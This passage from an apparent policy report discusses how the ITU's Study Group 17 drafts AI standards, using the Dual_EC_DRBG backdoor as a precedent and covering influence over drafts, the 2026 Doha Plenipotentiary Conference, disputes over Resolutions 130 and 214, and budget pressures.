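A dominant drafter could in theory go beyond setting the agenda and plant a weakness in a standard. In 2006 the US standards institute NIST published a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, which the US National Security Agency had promoted. Researchers soon showed that whoever chose its constants could have built in a backdoor. NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion of a backdoor. ISO had standardized it too, so neither a respected institute nor an international committee was enough protection.

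That kind of trick is harder to play in SG17's AI texts, because they contain general requirements and hardly any hidden mathematics. Suppliers are more likely to leave out an attack that their own products fail to withstand, which readers would find hard to distinguish from an honest oversight. Publishing drafts would be the best defence, since outside researchers could point out what was missing.

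An uncontested text can have effects well beyond the meeting. In 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping ITU standards on facial recognition, and that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. Adoption is easier because the standards are free and governments are ITU members. Easy adoption helps a small regulator when the text is good, but does harm when few people with different interests have examined it.

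Governments that worry about Chinese influence would therefore do better to review drafts than to stay away. The United Kingdom doubled its contributions between December and June. If the United States and EU countries sent as many as the United Kingdom, SG17 would have a much more balanced set of texts to discuss.

### The Doha conference

Governments last had a chance to change the ITU's mandate at the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha, from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to CircleID, 179 of the 194 Member States attended and 158 signed the Final Acts. More than four times as many governments attended as had sent delegations to SG17 in June.

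Companies and civil society had a smaller role in Doha than they have in a study group. The Internet Society explains that Sector Members attend as observers, without a vote and with few chances to speak in the main sessions. They can join informal meetings and try to persuade delegations. A company can submit text for an SG17 draft itself, but it needs a government to propose a change to Resolution 130.

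Bogdan-Martin won re-election with 164 of 173 votes, according to Pham in *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*, so the result cannot have depended on one side in the dispute over AI. Governments also chose the directors of the ITU's three bureaus, including the one that supports SG17.

ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) lists the closing announcement under a headline about consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications. The announced priorities include AI standards for security and interoperability, along with technical training in developing countries.

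Almost every government can support the goal of "secure and interoperable" AI. The United States can read it as limiting the work to technical matters, while China can read it as a reason to write more standards. The goal gives SG17 political backing for its AI programme but does not settle whether the programme should include general requirements or agent protocols, or cover only telecom uses.

The Final Acts may show how the conference resolved the disputed proposals, but the provisional version is still restricted to authorized ITU users. The closing announcement does not cover this, so it is not publicly known whether governments accepted the US changes to Resolution 214 or what they did with Resolution 130. The ITU's announcements still use "AI" rather than "super intelligence", which suggests that the change of name failed, but a press office's wording is weak evidence of what a resolution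 contains.

A decision on Resolution 214 could affect SG17 quickly. If governments accepted a ban on work that supports AI regulation, members could cite it to oppose a new draft or to ask for a narrower scope. Without one, SG17 can continue under the mandate of Question 16/17.

Money may limit the work in either case. In ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, the Secretary-General notes a request for additional funding for AI activities. The Council of the European Union wanted no nominal increase in the unit on which governments' contributions are based. With inflation at 2% a year, a fixed budget would lose almost 8% of its purchasing power over four years. SG17 already used only eight meeting rooms in June, down from twelve, so more AI drafts would probably leave less time for each one or for the group's other subjects.
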